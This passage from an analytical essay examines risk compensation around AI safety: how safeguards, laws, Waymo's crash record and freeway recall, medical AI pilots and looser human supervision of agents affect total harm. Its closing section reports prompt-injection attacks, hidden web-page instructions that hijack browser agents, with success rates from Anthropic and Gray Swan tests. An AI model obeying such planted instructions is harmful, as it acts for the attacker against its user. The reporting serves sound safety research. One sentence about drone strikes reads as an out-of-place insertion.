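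Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, argues that practical work of this kind greatly speeds up AI. He compares ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he thinks, newspapers would still give AI only minor mentions. Well-behaved models are more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and other companies can build products on them. He also compares this work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without those systems there would be no nuclear threat.

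Nielsen sees a dilemma in such work because it may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but it also brings dangerous ones closer. He doesn't conclude that researchers should stop.

Christiano defended his work on human feedback in a 2023 essay. He thought it had sped AI up only slightly, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and because companies would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. Without his work, he thought, people would have taken longer to realize what models could do, and progress might have been more sudden when they did. He also argued that researchers need to get basic methods working before they can make progress on harder problems. Nielsen admired the essay's honesty but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten very dangerous systems.

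Both could be right, because a technique can be essential to an industry even if the industry would soon have had it without any particular researcher. Nielsen's point is strongest on whether good behaviour was necessary for AI's commercial success, and the example of Tay suggests that it was. Christiano has the better argument on whether his research made the difference, because any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a strong reason to find some way of making it behave.

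Human feedback also makes answers clearer and closer to what users asked for, which has little to do with safety. Much of the growth in chatbot use would therefore have happened even if nobody had worried about harm, so it isn't risk compensation in the strict sense. Trammell suggested only that more reliable models may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Unlike human feedback, the filters on Fable 5 make the model less useful to anyone whose request they block.

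Another response is that making a model do what its user wants can increase the danger from users with bad intentions. Someone who gets past the restrictions on a well-trained model has a capable and obedient assistant. If this is right, getting better at making models do what users want makes the filters against misuse more important.

### How much do companies hold back?

The opposite view is that AI companies are moving nearly as fast as they can, so safeguards reduce the risk of releases that would happen anyway. Trammell took roughly this view in 2024, but added that this could change once companies could build systems with enormous benefits but large risks.

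Mythos Preview is the clearest sign of such a change. Anthropic had a finished model that it could have sold widely, and it published its reasons for holding it back. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* calls this rare and names OpenAI's GPT-2 as the last comparable case. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many people criticised the decision as too cautious. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, mainly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse rather than because it had built a better safeguard.

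Anthropic also limited the public release of Fable 5, which went on sale without most of its biology abilities. Six months later, the public still can't use it for several kinds of hacking or for professional biology research.

Two other releases are less informative because the safeguards were ready at launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have waited for them. In July 2025, OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent. As a precaution, it treated the agent as highly capable in biology and switched on the safeguards that its framework requires at that level. Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra precautions, after tests had set off an early warning about help with weapons of mass destruction.

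Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay at Anthropic either. In June, the company planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough computing capacity. If capacity was also short in April, Anthropic would have had less to lose by limiting Mythos Preview to a few customers. But a shortage can't explain why, after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid for a system that sends some requests to a weaker model and irritates its customers.

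These cases involve delays and restrictions, not permanent cancellations. Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it released a model of the same class within nine weeks. The length of the delay therefore matters. Suppose a model does 1 unit of harm a month while only vetted users have it, and 100 units a month once it is public without safeguards. If the company has safeguards, it releases the model publicly at once; if not, it holds the model back for a while and then releases it anyway, perhaps because a rival has done so. The table gives the harm over the first year, using invented numbers.

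| Months held back without safeguards | Harm without safeguards | Harm if safeguards remove 95% | Harm if safeguards remove 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 60 | 600 |
| 6 | 606 | 60 | 600 |
| 9 | 309 | 60 | 600 |
| 12 | 12 | 60 | 600 |

Strong safeguards reduce total harm unless the company would otherwise have held the model back for more than about eleven and a half months of the year. Weak safeguards increase total harm if the company trusts them enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back for just over six months of the year.

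The example leaves out what people do during the delay. Willison thought restricting Mythos Preview was reasonable because it let trusted teams fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. If they fix many, a later public release does less harm than an immediate one would have, which favours waiting. The example also assumes that the model's users are the only source of harm. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, holding this one back prevents much less harm.

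Anthropic's nine-week wait falls near the top of the table, but the company spent that time finishing the safeguards. Nobody knows how long it would have waited if the work had failed. It might have kept the model restricted for a year, or lifted the restriction within a month because a competitor released a model. Under version 3.0 of its policy, competitors' behaviour is explicitly a reason to do less. Good safeguards probably brought Anthropic's public release forward by months rather than years. If they work nearly as well in use as in tests, they probably reduced total harm from this class of model over the longer run.

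### What the laws limit

Companies can change their own frameworks, as Anthropic did in February. Laws are harder to change, and their restrictions on the use of AI can stay in place even when safeguards improve.

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their general behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. A more accurate scoring system would still be illegal. As long as people obey the law, wider deployment can't offset safety improvements for these uses, because they stay banned however safe the systems become. However, a ban also blocks any use that later becomes safe and valuable.

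The Act takes a different approach to what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their makers must manage risks, test for accuracy, provide for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements. They may then sell it to as many customers as they like. This resembles a company's release rule, which also sets a standard for each system without limiting its total use.

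Such rules would lead to wider use if people were waiting for them before adopting AI. Many employers already use screening software, so the rules would mostly make existing use safer or remove the worst products. But a cautious bank might buy its first system only because a legal standard reassures it. In July 2026, the EU postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so there is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

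California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law specifies which models are safe enough to release, and a developer can choose a weak framework as long as it publishes and follows it. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules, so a company that weakens its own framework may also set a weaker example for future laws.

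None of these laws caps total use, though the EU's comes closest to taking it into account. The European Commission can consider how many people and businesses use a general-purpose model when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, and models that do are subject to extra duties. The Act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Wide use can therefore trigger stricter requirements, but a developer that meets them can keep adding users.

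None of them measures total harm either. Incident reports could provide part of the count, but only for serious cases that someone notices and connects to AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A million small frauds wouldn't meet that threshold, however much damage they did in total. The law also doesn't require developers to report how many requests their models handle, so regulators who saw incidents double couldn't tell whether the models had become more dangerous or people were using them more. Nilsson found the same gap in road safety, where analysts often ignored the amount of traffic.

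The Risk Reports that Anthropic began under version 3.0 go further in one way, by assessing the overall risk from all its deployed models. But the company mostly judges its own work, and it could report that the risk is too high and still carry on.

The economics of accident law suggests a way to limit total use without a cap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes care, the precautions that lower harm per use, from activity, the amount of use. Safety standards mostly regulate care. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its models caused, however careful it had been, its costs would also rise with activity, giving it a reason to stop expanding when the harm from further use outweighed the earnings.

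Liability stops working for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a specialised insurer owned by the developers. An insurer could charge more for a model open to millions of people than for the same model restricted to a few vetted organisations. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because developers have less reason to prevent accidents that the insurer would pay for. Trout expects the arrangement to reduce harm only if the insurer monitors developers closely enough to make up for that.

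## Self-driving cars and medical AI: permission to operate in new settings

Figures on the harm from Waymo's driverless cars are public, whereas nobody counts the total harm from language models. US rules require robotaxi companies to report their crashes, and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also publishes its mileage. Regulators can allow its cars on some roads and not others, so researchers can see what evidence came before each new permission.

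### Waymo's crash rate and how it compares with people's

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports a 95% lower rate of crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Both figures include all such crashes involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt.

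The human rate comes from police crash records and state estimates of traffic in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. They also raise the human injury count, since about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

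The most recent peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's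 crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they counted only 22% of the 736 they considered from all companies.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car is a tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites an insurance study that compared Waymo with people driving recent models. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The injury figure is uncertain because there were only two injury claims against Waymo in the 25 million miles studied.

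Waymo's comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, its main cities get almost no snow, and its cars haven't driven enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out that the software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. These gaps seem unlikely to erase a difference as large as 80%, so there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do less harm per mile than human drivers on city streets.

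### Total crashes as the service grew

The next table combines Waymo's mileage reports with news reports of where the public could ride. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers one of the mileage reports.

| | Driverless miles so far | Cities | Freeway rides for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7 million | 3 | None |
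| September 2025 | 127 million | 5 | None |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 5 | In three areas |
| November 2026 | More than 271 million | 15 | Suspended everywhere |

Kusano and colleagues reported in an earlier paper a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, or about three crashes in total. By June 2026, the total had grown about 60-fold, to about 182, while mileage had grown 38-fold.

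Total injury crashes rose, and the rate per mile did not fall. The rate may have risen slightly, but the early figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate in those years could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. The human benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, as the mix of places and the method changed. Compared with human drivers, Waymo was about as safe in 2026 (82% fewer injury crashes) as in 2023 (85% fewer). The big drop in harm per mile came when software replaced the driver, and since then the total has grown mostly because the cars drive more.

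Whether those 182 crashes are extra harm depends on what the passengers would have done otherwise. If human drivers would otherwise have driven every Waymo mile in the same places, they would have had about 1,023 injury crashes.

| Share of Waymo's miles that replaced human driving | Change in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 841 fewer |
| 50% | About 330 fewer |
| 18% | No change |
| 0% | 182 more |

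Robotaxis lower the number of crashes if the share of their miles that replaces human driving is greater than Waymo's crash rate divided by the human one. The same calculation applies to drone strikes that replace ground raids. Even with the insurance institute's smaller reduction of 68%, a share of one third is enough. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, but the true share is probably well above a third, because Waymo describes its service as comparable to ordinary ride-hailing. Nobody seems to have measured it.

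### Could automation create enough extra travel?

On its safety page, Waymo argues that its cars could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total travel by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The figure is wrong, and it understates Waymo's case. If automation cut injury crashes per mile by 82% and people travelled 80% more, injury crashes would still fall by about two-thirds. Travel would have to grow by roughly 460%, to about 5.6 times its earlier level, before injury crashes returned to their earlier number. This holds only if the automated cars also take over the existing travel. Each human-driven mile that a robotaxi replaces avoids enough crashes to offset about 4.6 new robotaxi miles, but if robotaxis replace no human driving, every mile they travel adds harm.

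In an experiment published in 2018, Mustapha Harb and colleagues tried to measure how much more people would travel if they owned a self-driving car. They gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, who could also run errands without them. The distance driven rose by 83%, some of it with no passenger in the car. That increase is above Waymo's mistaken limit but less than a fifth of the real margin. The sample was tiny, and people will probably use a free novelty more than something they have to pay for.

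Robotaxi passengers pay for each trip, which should limit the increase in travel. Waymo cites studies in which shared automated cars greatly reduce total travel, but the reduction depends on people giving up their own cars or sharing rides.

Most of this extra travel wouldn't be risk compensation. Harb's volunteers travelled more because someone else was driving, not because the car had become safer. Safety matters more to the company and its regulators, who decide where the cars may go.

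### The move onto freeways

Until November 2025, Waymo kept its public service on urban and suburban roads, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). It then opened freeways to some riders around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) says the company based the decision on real-world performance, including millions of freeway miles with employees and guests. Employees had been able to take driverless freeway trips in Phoenix since early 2024.

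Waymo collected evidence on freeways before offering freeway rides to the public, but that evidence was limited. Critical events are rarer on freeways, Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said in a briefing quoted in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025), so there are fewer chances to see how the system handles them. The company supplemented the evidence with closed-course tests and simulation.

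NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

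The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November. One car also tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

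No one could have predicted the failures in freeway construction zones from the record on city streets, because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. Ordinary freeway driving was a poor guide too, because a car can drive a very long way in normal traffic without meeting a closed lane. That makes a construction zone almost a separate setting within the freeway. Waymo had evidence that its cars could handle freeways, but had to infer that they could handle the rare situations where they later failed.

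The testing that regulators require is too short to show that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so an average driver would most likely complete all 100,000 miles without a serious crash. To show with 95% confidence that its car has fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, a company would need about 14 million miles without one. Testing on that scale is hard to do before launch, so much of the evidence has to come from the public service after launch.

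None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so nothing so far suggests that total harm rose. Freeway driving may even have lowered it, because human drivers generally have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, and a robotaxi that can't use the freeway has to take the streets. California reacted to the danger to construction workers, which a count of crashes would have missed. It closed only the setting where the cars had failed, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

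Jang's study suggests that crash records from some cities are of little help in predicting the crash rate in another. It combined Waymo's crash reports from four cities with data on roads, pedestrians and past crashes, and forecast the rate in places where it had no usable record. For Miami, the forecast ranged from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold difference. The middle estimate, 0.68, is doubtful because Waymo's actual rate by the same measure was at least 2.9 in all four cities, but the width of the range is still a reason for caution about new cities. In the model, three crashes in the first million miles in Miami would triple the middle estimate, and no crashes would more than halve it.

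In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo then issued a recall because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for water they couldn't cross. A city that floods more often than Phoenix is a more dangerous setting for that software, even if the two cities' streets look much alike.

Waymo cites a RAND study to argue for expanding before the technology is perfect. RAND modelled the introduction of driverless cars and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for city streets, where Waymo has a large measured safety advantage, but it is weaker for a new setting, where the advantage is still a guess.

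Reimer takes a stricter view. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he told Sataua. Expansion would reduce crashes even if robotaxis were only slightly safer than human drivers, as long as they replace human driving. But Reimer may be right about what the public will accept, as the withdrawal of Cruise's cars after a single accident suggests.

Other companies' expansion will be harder to judge. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, which is needed to calculate harm per mile. The insurance institute found that only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

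### When a person must still watch the road

Driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise steer and control speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. The insurance institute notes that this brings different risks from full automation. Watching a machine that nearly always works is tiring, and many drivers trust it too much.

Ian Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, drivers using a Volvo system that keeps the car in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Drivers compensated more as they got used to the system, so a short test would have missed much of the effect.

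In a 2021 institute study of speeding, Samuel Monfort and colleagues found that drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the limit on motorways when they used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car in front, with or without lane-centring. They estimated that the extra speed alone would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The estimate left out the benefit of keeping a longer distance from the car in front, so it doesn't show the systems' net effect on fatal crashes.

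Crash records fit the idea that drivers offset much of the safety gain from partial automation by becoming less attentive. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, even though simpler features such as automatic emergency braking clearly do. Inattention may not be the only reason, because drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, where there are fewer crashes to prevent.

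Full automation removes this kind of offset. With driver assistance, as with anti-lock brakes, the person who feels safer also controls the risk. A robotaxi passenger who feels safe can fall asleep without making the trip more dangerous. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, and the software doesn't get bored or follow other cars more closely because its sensors have improved. Any offset has to come from extra trips, from other people on the road who take more chances around a cautious car, or from the company's decision to send its cars onto freeways.

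The offset from expanding onto freeways is also easier to see than the offset from drivers paying less attention. Expansion is a single decision that a company announces and a regulator can reverse, as California did within a week of the incident on Highway 101. Drivers' attention fades in private, and millions of owners can switch on an assistance system wherever its software allows.

### AI that acts without a doctor

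In medicine, the most impressive results come from tests without real patients. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

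If every wrong diagnosis did the same harm, harm per use in the hard cases would fall with the error rate, from 64 errors per 100 patients to 17. Use would have to grow almost fourfold to cancel that gain, and about 2.7-fold for the emergency cases.

But these numbers can't go into the formula, because simulated cases measure correct answers, not harm. No simulated patient gets worse while waiting for a result, has a bad reaction to a drug or leaves out an important symptom out of embarrassment. Harm also depends on how serious the mistakes are. Suppose the AI made 20 errors in 100 emergency cases and the physicians made 53, but the AI's errors were on average three times as harmful. The AI would then do more harm, 60 units against 53. A set of difficult published cases also includes few people with nothing seriously wrong. Such people make up much of an ordinary doctor's day, and the main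 danger for them is unnecessary treatment.

Regulators have asked for more direct evidence when they let AI act alone, at least in narrow tasks. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the kind of place where doctors would later use it. The program identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The agency limited it to that disease and excluded people with certain eye problems or previous eye treatment.

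This permission followed evidence from the new setting. As before, whether the program reduces harm depends on what it replaces. Of 100 people with the disease, the program finds 87. That is an improvement if they would otherwise have had no eye examination, but a specialist who finds 95 would have caught eight more.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot programme that lets an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state limited the programme to about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class alone, and the system was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

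Doctronic's main evidence came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. It told the state that its treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. A renewal is probably easier, because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but it has its own dangers, such as failing to notice that a patient has become pregnant, started another medicine or developed kidney disease since the last prescription. Matching doctors' plans also doesn't measure how patients fared afterwards.

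Reviewing the first renewals was a sensible way to collect evidence from the new setting while a doctor could still catch mistakes, but the review was too small to rule out rare ones. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The pilot could also prevent some harm, because patients who can't get a renewal in time may stop taking a medicine they need. To find out whether it prevents more harm than it causes, Utah would have to follow the patients, including those who would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

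## How people supervise AI agents as they become more reliable

In Utah, the state decided when doctors could stop reviewing each prescription renewal. Most people who use AI agents decide for themselves when to stop reviewing each action the agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For example, an agent can log in and cancel a hotel booking instead of only explaining how to do it, as a chatbot would.

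Anyone who sets up an agent chooses which accounts and files it can access, how long it can work before reporting back, and which actions need a person's approval. A cautious user might let an email agent read messages and draft replies, but approve each reply before it is sent. After a month without a mistake, the same user may let it send routine replies without approval and connect it to the company's customer records.

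Connecting the agent to more accounts moves it into a more dangerous setting, while dropping the approval step raises the harm per use because the user catches fewer mistakes. If the agent makes a harmful mistake in a share f of its tasks, and the user catches a share c of those mistakes in time, then a share f × (1 − c) of tasks end in harm. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Tasks with a mistake | Mistakes the user catches | Tasks that end in harm |
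|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Better model, same checks | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Better model, looser checks | 1% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Better model, no checks | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The better model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but looser checks more than cancel the gain, even if users give it no more tasks. The harm a user can add by checking less is limited, though. Someone who used to catch 90% of mistakes can at worst let ten times as many through, so a model that became more than ten times as reliable would be safer even if that person never checked its work again. The limit is higher for more careful supervisors. For someone who used to catch 99%, the model would have to become more than a hundred times as reliable.

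### What users of Claude Code did

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic measured how both behaviors change as users gain experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
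| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. The approval figures compare people with fewer than 50 sessions to people with about 750.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but differently. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less impressed, noting in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

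Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which could include stopping a mistake. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. An interruption comes after the agent has started acting, so it can come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

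The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic also looked at agents its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so people supervise least closely on the tasks where the agent has the most chances to make a mistake. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

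### Better models, habit or harder tasks?

The length of turns rose smoothly, but it should have jumped with each new model if better models were the main reason for the increase. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work while the product improved. Better models could still be a cause, since users may take weeks to notice an improvement, as drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer.

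The rise in automatic approval is even harder to explain. Everyone in that comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025. People need time to complete 750 sessions, so the most experienced users were generally working with newer models. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session. Since new users start with manual approval, part of the change may just be people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

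Harder tasks probably account for some of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The estimated value of the average task, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. People who were experts in the subject of their task got about 12 actions from the agent per instruction, compared with about five for novices. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. From novice to expert, that adds up to about 40% more actions, compared with a raw gap of 140%. So most of the gap came from differences in the work, the users and the models.

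The only figures that track success and supervision together come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions is what one would expect if there was simply less to correct.

Habit and growing trust therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the change, alongside harder tasks, but the data don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show whether more mistakes went uncaught, which determines how much of the safety gain is offset.

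The kind of work changed too. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21%. A programmer can find a mistake in unfinished code before anyone uses it, but a mistake in a live system may affect customers immediately. New kinds of users may explain part of this shift, so it doesn't show that the same people took more risk.

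Anthropic believes that models could already handle more freedom than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". If so, by Trammell's reasoning, users have plenty of room to respond to further improvements. Part of Anthropic's evidence is an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that is a poor success rate for an agent working alone.

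### Checking a system that is usually right

Keeping the approval step helps only if people use it to check. According to a figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't show that users are careless. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses an automatic reviewer for actions that its standing rules don't cover, and the reviewer approves about 96% of them. The two figures cover different sets of actions, so they don't show whether people or software check better. An experiment can show more, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

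*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had been trained to use AI.

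In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and let some of them consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Based on those figures, access would raise people's average accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than 37.5% of the time, and an assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise it by about 23 points.

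Relying on a good assistant can be sensible even though it makes people worse at handling the assistant's mistakes, which offsets part of the benefit. This reliance becomes more dangerous when a mistake does far more harm than a correct answer does good, which is true of many actions an agent can take but not of puzzles.

Asking people to approve more actions won't necessarily improve their supervision. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, cite research showing that people learn to dismiss security warnings when they see too many. Users may likewise learn to agree without reading if an agent constantly asks for confirmation. Anthropic similarly advises governments not to require approval of every action, and argues that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells the agent and would lose business if such a rule made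 it tedious to use, but the research on warnings supports its point.

Cursor's reviewer reduces how often the agent asks the user for approval. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to do the job. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user, but users also see much less of what the agent is doing.

Making mistakes easy to undo could also weaken the checks. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if software can easily reverse an agent's errors, developers will be tempted to let the agent guess more often about what the user wants. They call this risk compensation and acknowledge that nobody has measured it in agents. They propose counting every reversal against the agent that caused it, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about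 8,000 of the roughly one million actions sampled.

### A browser agent and hidden instructions

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and buys things for its user. Some pages contain hidden instructions for the agent, and if it follows them, it acts on behalf of whoever wrote the page. As Anthropic widened access to Claude for Chrome, it published how often such attacks succeeded in tests.

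In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported that attacks on the browser agent worked 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic opened the agent to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before a wider release. Users chose which sites the agent could visit, and the agent asked for approval before risky actions such as purchases.

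By November, Anthropic had a new model and better safeguards. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, it put the attack success rate at about 1%, this time against an attacker that adapted its methods, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. It opened the agent to all Max subscribers, then to everyone on a paid plan in December.

The safety gain seems to have caused the wider access, since Anthropic had said in advance that it was waiting for better safety. The attack success rate fell from 11.2% to 1%, so the number of successful attacks would stay the same if agents met about 11 times as many attacks. The trial had 1,000 users, so growing to 11,000 would be enough if each user met as many attacks as before, and Anthropic must have far more paying subscribers than that. The total number of successful attacks could therefore easily have risen. But the rates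 only cover attempted attacks, and there is no public count of how often the agent's users meet a malicious page. A popular agent may also attract attackers who would have ignored the trial.

Models still vary widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models with such instructions, and every model failed at least sometimes. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that in a later Gray Swan test using 15 attacks, attackers took control of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

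### How much more often could a better agent run?

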